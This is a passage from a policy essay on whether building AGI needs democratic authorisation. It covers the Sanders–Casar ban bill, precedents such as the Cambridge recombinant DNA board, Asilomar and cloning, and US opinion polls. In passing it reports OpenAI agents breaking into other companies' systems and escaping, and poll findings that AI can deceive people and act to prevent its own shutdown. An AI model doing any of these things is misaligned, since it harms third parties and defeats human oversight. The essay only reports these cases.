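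This history is a good reason to distrust a general requirement for permission, but it doesn't show that permission is never needed. Printing spread from city to city over decades, so people could see its effects and respond to them. Gutenberg also didn't announce a plan to transform Europe, whereas the labs have stated their goal in advance, which makes it possible to ask the public before they reach it. The internet is a mixed example of building without permission, because it grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for, and in 1992 Congress passed a law that helped open the main research network to commercial traffic. The comparison with printing will hold up well if AGI arrives as gradually, but it fails if one system changes everything within a few years.

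Defenders of free enterprise object to requiring permission at all. They argue that in a free society people may make and sell what they like, and those who want to stop them have to give a reason. If a majority could forbid a technology because it disliked the future the technology would bring, it could also forbid an unpopular religion or newspaper. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a democracy in which the majority decides what is good and organises all of society around it. He notes that liberal norms keep Christians from forcing others to attend church.

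That is a strong argument against a public vote on ordinary products, or on which opinions a chatbot may express. It's weaker for AGI, because people can choose not to attend church but may not be able to avoid living with AGI. Mushkani and colleagues add that people produce the data from which AI learns, so they have a claim to help govern it. If so, the labs aren't simply using their own property. But freedom of enterprise does require critics to show that AGI would do serious harm to others or take away their power to govern themselves, not just that most people find it distasteful.

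Delay can also kill people. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the November elections, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports the exchange. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would eventually save some of those who die of disease, then each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented, and the people who die haven't consented to the delay any more than others have consented to the risk of building AGI.

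Aguirre would reply that specialised tools can provide the medical benefits. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with far less computing power than a frontier language model needs. But tools may deliver those benefits more slowly than AGI would, and too late for a patient who is already dying. That patient may reasonably accept a large risk for himself, but not on behalf of healthy people who would rather wait. Neither group has a right to decide for the other, which is a reason to use a procedure in which both are heard, and a reason not to treat "no AGI until further notice" as a neutral starting point.

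### When a legislature says nothing

Some people think the public has already given its permission, because a democratic government has decided to let the labs proceed. Lazar and Pascal accept that citizens may govern through representatives, and those representatives have the power to stop the labs but haven't used it. American voters also elected a president who favours speed. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models.

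This is a serious problem for the claim that the labs' pursuit of AGI is self-evidently undemocratic. A company that acts within laws that voters can change is not seizing power. But a legislature's silence resembles agreement only if the legislature has considered the question, and Congress has barely begun to. Sanders and Casar put the question to Congress directly with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill the next day.

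*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. A court that read "broad range" loosely might apply the definition to GPT-6 Astra.

The House bill's pause on advanced development would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that frontier models passed some years ago. Companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of frontier labs endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe,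 a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Both bills went to committees and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Ansari wants Democrats to put the ban at the top of their agenda on their first day in control.

Most other proposals do not address whether AGI should be built. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Construction would then wait for a public decision, but that decision would be about safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June Trump set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before release, and that in September ten House members from both parties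 asked their leaders to speed up existing oversight bills. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models but does not address whether anyone should build AGI, and no national legislature appears to have voted on that question.

Even when Congress knows about a proposal, its silence is hard to interpret. Most bills never get out of committee, and a president can veto a bill that majorities in both houses support. If the new Congress held hearings on the ban and then voted it down, the labs could fairly claim some democratic permission, but they could claim much less if nobody scheduled the bill for a vote.

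### Mandate, veto or regulation

"Public authorisation" could refer to several arrangements. Under a prior mandate, nobody may build AGI until the public or its representatives have approved it. Under a public veto, labs may proceed unless the public uses an agreed procedure to stop them. Under ordinary regulation, labs may proceed if they follow rules such as those on testing and security.

| | Prior mandate | Public veto | Ordinary regulation |
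|---|---|---|---|
| If the public makes no decision | Nobody may build AGI | Labs may build it | Labs may build it within the rules |
| What people outside the labs judge | Whether they want AGI | Whether they object to it | Whether it meets the rules |
| Who loses most from indecision | People whom AGI would help | People whom AGI would harm | People whom the rules fail to protect |

A country can combine all three. Under Finland's 1987 nuclear energy law, a new reactor needed a government decision that it served the overall good of society, and parliament had to confirm that decision. The host town could refuse the reactor, and a safety authority checked the design. Parliament rejected one reactor in 1993 and approved another in 2002, so its approval was not automatic.

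Lazar and Pascal's "greenlight" is a mandate given in advance, but their premises don't strictly require one. People also govern a project if they can stop it, as long as they hear about it in time and can still undo it. AGI might not meet either condition. The labs keep many results secret, and the public heard about OpenAI's agents only after they had broken into other companies' systems. The argument from self-government therefore supports a mandate in advance if AGI would be hard to reverse. Otherwise, it supports a veto and a duty on the labs to disclose what they are building. Lazar and Pascal's fear that a safe AGI would displace human government also supports a mandate that expires unless the legislature renews it.

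The argument from imposed risk supports regulation when precautions can reduce the danger to a level that people already accept from other technologies. When they can't, it supports a mandate, because those at risk should then decide whether the benefits are worth it. Regulation can also fail. A federal agency had approved the drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which Seger and colleagues blame largely on BP's decisions to cut costs. An oil company can at least pay for some of the damage afterwards.

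Himmelreich's objections, freedom of enterprise and the history of printing all favour regulation over a mandate, and these arguments seem sufficient for most AI, including powerful systems with narrow uses. The harm from delay is an objection only to an open-ended mandate, since a law could require the legislature to vote by a fixed date. Patients would then know that nobody could block AGI by never discussing it.

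The Sanders and Casar bill combines a mandate with regulation. Advanced systems that fall short of its definition of superintelligence would need an agency's approval, as medicines do. Anything that met the definition would stay illegal until a later Congress changed the law. Because the definition is broad, that Congress would probably be voting on whether to allow AGI.

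## How societies have decided about other contested research

A legislature voting on whether to build AGI would have precedents. Cities and parliaments have decided whether researchers could alter genes, clone babies or work with nerve gas, and scientists have sometimes tried to settle such questions first. Most of these decisions let the work continue under conditions, and the refusals that lasted were mostly about things few people badly wanted.

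### The Cambridge review board

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy the result. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In 1976 Harvard was planning a $380,000 laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It would meet the P3 standard, the third of four levels of physical containment defined by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research.

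*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard advertised in a newspaper's classified section a public meeting about the building, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of the university's own biologists objected, and a local weekly ran an article called "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called two hearings. In the recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who didn't know the abbreviations.

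After the second hearing, on 7 July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT accepted the moratorium and later agreed to three more months. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

The city manager chose the members. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because each side would try to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of biologists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and few of them had open minds about it. He appointed nine residents instead, though the health commissioner soon gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest. That left four women and four men:

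- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a physician specialising in infectious diseases
- a structural engineer
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who became chair

The board met for four months and heard 75 hours of testimony (Park and Thacher, *Dealing With Experts*, 1977). The witnesses included NIH officials, prominent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that opposed Harvard's plans. One member compared the board to a jury, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986). The members could not measure the risks themselves, so they judged which of the disagreeing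 experts had the stronger arguments. Krimsky later wrote that many assurances of safety had rested on analogies and on extrapolation from very little data.

In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. Researchers would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, and a new city committee would oversee all the work. The city's rules also gave technicians a place on the universities' own safety committees (National Library of Medicine). George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board, though Meselson thought its precautions strict enough for P4 work (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

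On 7 February Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. The council then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, which included a prohibition on P4 research. Councillor Barbara Ackermann thought the research worthwhile and doubted that the city could stop it. If scientists can't work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

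### How much the board decided

The board's task was to judge whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge, and it treated larger questions, such as whether genetic engineering should exist, as beyond that task. Its eight members could only advise on one kind of laboratory in one city, whereas Kitcher's ideal representatives would choose a whole research agenda. Park and Thacher, who wrote for Science for the People's magazine, regretted that the board hadn't asked who stood to gain from the technology or what alternatives people were ignoring.

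The members went beyond their task when they wrote that knowledge, whether "for its own sake or for its potential benefits", could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". This principle is close to the argument that building AGI needs authorisation because of its dangers. The eight residents reached it after hearing the scientists' case for going ahead.

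Sources disagree about how much the decision constrained anyone. Time's *DOOMSDAY* called the city's standards "only slightly more strict" than the national ones. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the moratorium delayed no work, since Harvard's laboratory wasn't finished. But MIT had P3 facilities ready by January, so the last 30-day extension probably did delay work there. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the new law forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Scheffler also writes that Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who expected delays at home, did some of his gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory.

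The law lasted about a year before the city accidentally repealed it in 1978. Apparently nobody noticed until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Biogen wanted clear rules before it spent millions of dollars, so it negotiated with the city to revive the law. The council passed a revised version in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci dissenting. Scheffler counts 90 communities in Greater Boston that had passed their own rules by 2024, by which time the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

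Scheffler thinks the public argument in Cambridge helped the biotechnology industry settle there. Neighboring Somerville had never held such a debate, and when the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory there in 1981, 200 worried residents turned up and the company left. Biogen's managers preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought". They also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so Cambridge's rules don't fully explain why the industry settled there, but they evidently didn't drive it away.

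The same city later stopped a line of work completely. In 1983 residents learned that a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, was testing nerve and blister agents for the Defense Department in a local laboratory. The firm had asked officials to keep the laboratory's purpose secret. A committee of 16, most of them with scientific training, concluded that the benefits did not justify "lethal risks to the general public". The health commissioner banned five chemicals, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in 1985. So a local public can refuse even research that the military wants, if the law gives it power over the place where the work happens. The firm could presumably have done the tests in another town.

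### Asilomar

Scientists had already made their own decision about recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss whether to resume. Berg (1995), an organiser, recalls that lawyers, journalists and government officials also attended. The group concluded that the research should proceed under strict guidelines, despite outspoken opposition from some prominent participants. The following year the NIH issued guidelines based largely on those discussions.

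The halt was a sacrifice for researchers eager to do the work. Alex Capron, who attended the meeting, remembers that the organisers had called it because of the dangers, but most participants were excited about the experiments (WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*). Researchers also had a reason to settle the matter themselves. Berg later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

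Cambridge had the public debate that the scientists had feared, and its board reached much the same conclusion as they had, that the research could continue with added precautions. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA since, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. This suggests that the scientists judged the danger well enough and could have trusted the public more.

The Asilomar agreement lasted partly because the NIH could refuse grants to anyone who ignored its guidelines. The NIH had no such power over private companies, and Congress never extended the guidelines to them. This is one reason towns wrote their own rules.

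### Human cloning

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, people realised that someone might soon clone a person. Legislatures decided whether to allow it, usually with advice from ethics committees and without asking the public directly. Dozens of countries now prohibit reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain passed its law in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that its existing rules had a gap.

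Countries found it much harder to agree at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost every government opposed the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for medical research as well, while Britain and others wanted to permit that. After four years the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that each side could interpret differently.

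The restraint has nevertheless held, and there has been no verified case of a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one in 2002 but never provided evidence. The United States still has no federal ban because Congress, like the United Nations, was divided over research cloning.

Human cloning shows that people can hold a technology back, as Lazar and Pascal argue, but the restraint was unusually easy. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 reconstructed embryos, so trying the method on people would have caused many miscarriages and probably the births of some very sick children. It also helped that few parents and no armies wanted clones.

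### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it over six weeks that summer. Anyone could attend one of about 675 meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers found widespread unease, little support for early commercial planting, and strong distrust of the government and the companies.

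Critics objected that these people had chosen to take part, so they were likely to care more about GM crops, and to oppose them more, than the average citizen. The organisers had partly foreseen this problem and also recruited 77 people who had not previously been involved. They discussed the subject in small groups, spent two weeks learning about it, and then met again. This group began with milder views. As they learned more, they acknowledged more possible benefits, but their worries also hardened. A separate survey by academics who evaluated the debate found that much of the public was undecided or ambivalent. The debate therefore probably made real British opposition look stronger than it was.

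The government had promised only to take the debate's results into account. In March 2004 it announced that it saw no scientific case for a blanket ban, and approved one variety of GM maize under conditions. Bayer, the manufacturer, withdrew the maize within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. British farmers still grew no GM crops commercially, as most participants had asked. This outcome owed less to the debate than to Bayer's commercial decision, made in a market where supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients because shoppers disliked them.

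### Harvard's balloon

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the particles behaved. This amount could not have affected the climate. The team intended to test the balloon first, in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any dust.

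The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them and that the research could lead to a technology with worldwide and perhaps irreversible effects. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended that the team wait until it had discussed the research with the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended.

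SCoPEx ended without a public vote. A few organisations objected, a contractor withdrew and the lead scientist eventually turned to other work. Supporters of the research can fairly complain that an unelected group stopped it, and opponents can answer that the people who started it were also unelected. In a similar case a few months later, the elected council of Alameda, California, voted to stop researchers from spraying sea salt off the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although its consultants had found no significant health risk.

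Neither refusal ended research on climate cooling. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to such research, including small outdoor experiments, and the private company Stardust raised $60 million to develop a geoengineering system.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and experts think it would take at least a decade. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

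In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. The scientists recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. Several of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, dropped her project.

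In 2025, researchers met in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere to discuss which research on mirror life to restrict. Almost everyone agreed that mirror cells should not be made. They disagreed about research that could lead to them, especially work on a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell build mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* that the distant prospect of a mirror organism was no reason to stop research on mirror molecules. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock and complained that countries still had no coordinated plan for it.

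So far scientists have led this discussion, much as they did at Asilomar. A conference held there in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary was also by invitation, though its list of about 300 people included social scientists, journalists and campaigners (Inf'OGM). Unlike the scientists of 1975, who wanted to resume work they had paused, those who warned about mirror bacteria want nobody to create them.

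### Comparing the cases with AGI

Campaigners have often cited past decisions about contested research as precedents. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 cited human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. It asked labs to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months, but no lab did. In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", the researcher Katja Grace gave a longer list, including medical research that could have saved many lives, to counter the common belief that people never hold back from a valuable technology. Her list shows that people sometimes do, but whether they could hold back from AGI depends on how closely it resembles the cases where they succeeded.

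| | Is it clear what is restricted? | How many actors? | Commercial or military value | Easy to detect? | Is delay cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Yes, by containment level | Many laboratories | Uncertain, later very high | No | Fairly |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes | Few | Low | Not before a birth | Yes |
| GM crops in Britain | Yes | Few seed companies, many farmers | High for the companies | Yes, by testing plants | Yes, for shoppers |
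| SCoPEx | Yes, one experiment | One team | Low | Yes | Disputed |
| Mirror bacteria | The cell is, the steps towards it aren't | Few so far | Low so far | Not inside a laboratory | Yes |
| AGI | No | A few labs in several countries | Very high | Partly | Disputed |

AGI looks fairly easy to restrain if judged by the number of actors involved. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, whereas many university laboratories could join pieces of DNA. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, although an outside observer can't tell what is being trained in them. Both advantages could shrink if researchers learned to train capable systems with much less computing power.

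A bigger problem is that AGI has no standard definition. Cambridge could write "P3" into its rules because the NIH had already defined it, but lawmakers have to use substitutes for AGI, such as the amount of computation. Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel, since people who agree about the final product still argue over which earlier step to prohibit, although a biologist could at least recognise a mirror bacterium.

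AGI differs from cloning most in its commercial value. Cambridge's history shows how money can change a public decision. According to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, Vellucci told him privately in 1982 that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes. A government that expected AGI to bring wealth and military power would be under much more pressure to approve it than to approve cloning, and its voters might be too.

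In most of the successful cases, people gave up little by waiting because they had substitutes. British shoppers had plenty of other food, and infertile couples had other treatments. Chemists can make mirror medicines without a mirror cell. People would also give up little by delaying AGI if Tool AI can substitute for it, as Aguirre argues.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many AI researchers to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. No agency backed these principles as the NIH had backed the earlier guidelines, and the labs raced each other anyway. The White House Accord also lacks an agency to back it.

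A local vote would also protect people less from AGI than it did from recombinant DNA. Cambridge residents mainly worried about bacteria in their own air and sewers, so they would have been somewhat safer if the experiments had moved to Belmont. An AI system can affect people in Cambridge wherever its developer runs it.

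## What opinion polls show and what they cannot settle

Pollsters can question a cross-section of a country within a week, whereas a public hearing reaches only the people who turn up. By late 2026 they had asked Americans about AI many times, mostly about the pace of development or the need for rules. Few questions were about whether anyone should build AGI or superintelligence at all.

### Questions about superhuman AI

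The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll alongside its Statement in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read descriptions of two kinds of system, then said how each should be developed, if at all. "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" corresponded to superintelligence.

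| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Other answers | 26% | 20% |

The figures for expert-level AI come partly from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The breakdown of the cautious answers on superhuman AI comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute.

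Only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as concluding that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95% includes everyone whose answer was unclear and about 11% who would let companies develop it through normal business processes. The 64% who chose "never" or "only after confirmation" are a fairer measure of opposition.

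The descriptions may have influenced the answers. Respondents read that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within weeks or months, and that it might bring "enormous benefits". They didn't dismiss the benefits of advanced AI. For example, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI and presses for public oversight of it, asked about the same condition in June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels. About 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. The question didn't mention anything people would have to give up, so the statement was easy to agree with.

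In Britain, YouGov polled for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 and found that 60% would support outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI.

### Questions about pace

Pollsters who don't campaign on AI have mostly asked how fast it is developing. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. They used a panel that NORC recruits at random, which usually represents the population better than volunteers do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right.

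The share saying "too quickly" had hardly changed since February, when it was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The escape of OpenAI's agents and the labs' calls for pacing seem to have made little difference to this answer.

People can want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Neither result shows how many people would accept AGI if it arrived in 2050 instead of 2030.

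Polls sponsored by groups with different aims have found similar caution. In spring 2025, Gallup ran a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. About 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

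People can also be worried about AI or want protection from it without having a view on AGI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported that more than 73% of the 2,122 American adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits.

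The best comparison that extends beyond the United States and Europe is a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. About half of adults in the United States, Brazil and Australia were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with only 16% in South Korea. This difference makes it risky to assume that people elsewhere share Americans' wish to slow down, but it doesn't show that South Koreans want AGI, because Pew didn't ask about it.

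### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute also asked its respondents to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation of AI systems by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures, described as "regulatory guardrails", to the ban by 66% to 21%.

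Support for the ban differed by 42 percentage points, even though its description was almost identical both times. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) plausibly interprets the higher figure more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll might also have been lower if respondents had been offered the option of building superhuman AI immediately under strict rules.

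Answers to questions about beating China also depend on the alternatives offered. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage", while 17% preferred to give developers freedom to innovate. These results are compatible, since people can value national advantage more than developers' freedom but less than safety. Either result quoted alone could mislead readers about how much Americans care about winning the race.

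When pollsters ask about competition with China without offering an alternative, people seem moderately concerned. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while another 34% considered it somewhat important. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked people to rate several priorities separately. About 80% rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

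Concrete examples can also change people's answers. *FOCUS POLL*, by the consultancy Slingshot Strategies, found that voters leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it generally. When the poll described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more voters supported that use than opposed it. A question about AGI that designs cancer drugs might likewise get more support than one about AGI alone.

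### When the middle option wins

Suppose that 35% of a country's citizens want AGI as fast as possible, 40% want it only after proof of safety, and 25% never want it. No option has a majority. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully say that 65% reject building AGI as fast as possible, and a lab could truthfully say that 75% reject a permanent ban, because both figures include the 40% who want proof of safety first.

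In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested comparing options in pairs. If the choice were between proof and speed, the people who never want AGI would probably vote for proof, which would win by 65% to 35%. If it were between proof and a permanent ban, those who want speed would probably vote for proof because it would leave them a chance of getting AGI. Proof would then win by 75% to 25%. It would beat both alternatives, even though 60% of citizens had a different first choice.

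This happens whenever people see the options as a scale from most permissive to strictest, prefer options closer to their own, and neither end has a majority. But some people who want speed might not see the options that way. They might fear that demanding proof would hold back their own country while its rivals continued, and so prefer a permanent worldwide ban to a demand for proof. If 30 of the 35 percentage points of support for speed came from people who felt this way, the ban would beat proof by 55% to 45%.

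The result would then depend on how the 40% who want proof rank the other two options. If they all preferred the ban to speed, the ban would beat both alternatives, even though only 25% rank it first. If they all preferred speed to the ban, there would be no overall winner, because the ban would beat proof, proof would beat speed, and speed would beat the ban.

Proof could also lose to speed if more than 15 of the 25 percentage points who oppose AGI preferred speed. These opponents might expect the labs to pass a weak safety test and then claim public approval, which an open race wouldn't give the labs.

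In the AI Policy Institute's poll, guardrails beat both alternatives, a temporary ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%. The temporary ban resembles the middle option in the invented example, since it would end once someone proved that more powerful systems were safe. But it was the strictest of the institute's three options, and it lost. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore determine which one is in the middle, and perhaps which one wins.

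### Are these settled opinions?

Researchers interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues many people changed sides from one interview to the next with no clear pattern. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that these people had no real view and were answering almost at random to oblige the interviewer. He called such answers "non-attitudes". In a later experiment, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented.

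Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of the instability. People with a steady view may answer differently each time if they have to guess what the question means. His explanation fits polls about AGI well, since even experts disagree about what the term covers.

There is some evidence that people answer poll questions about AI without having a real opinion. In February, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure whether AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC results, the three answers about pace account for nearly everyone, so some people may have picked one without having much of an opinion. Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported various approaches to developing advanced AI. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development had the most support, but 52% supported unrestricted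 development, so at least a few must have supported both.

Differences between age groups also vary from poll to poll. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The two polls used different questions and samples, and together they don't establish which generation is more worried.

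Most people know something about AI, though often not the facts that matter most for AGI. Bryson Gillette asked respondents 16 questions about what AI could already do. Only 24% got 12 or more right, and 15% got seven or fewer right. Just under half knew AI could deceive people, and fewer knew it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

Bryson Gillette found that people who scored higher on knowledge of AI were more opposed to superhuman AI, which suggests that opposition does not come mainly from ignorance. In the highest-scoring group, 72% chose "never" or "only after confirmation", compared with 49% in the lowest-scoring group. But knowing that AI can deceive would both raise a person's score and give them a reason for caution. The result also depends on how one measures knowledge, because people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually favourable to unrestricted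 development.

Opinions could also change once people see AI's effects for themselves. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks its dangers will stay theoretical for voters until then. He and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs noted that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

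Defenders of polls can fairly answer the objection that respondents are poorly informed by pointing to elections. Many voters know little about the candidates' policies, and few people think this makes an election void. A good random sample even includes people who would never vote.

An election gets its authority from the conditions under which people vote, rather than from how well each voter has thought about the issues. Voters know the rules beforehand, the candidates criticise one another during the campaign, and voters know that the result will bind them, though they can usually reverse it at the next election. Poll respondents have had no notice of the question and have no reason to expect that anything will follow from their answers.

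### Acceptance and decision

Polls can still test claims about what the public accepts. A lab that said Americans had embraced the race to superintelligence would be wrong on the available evidence. Most people favour caution in polls by news organisations, campaigners and a think tank that wants America to lead, even when the questions are worded quite differently. If later polls showed broad support for building AGI, that would be evidence that the public accepts it.

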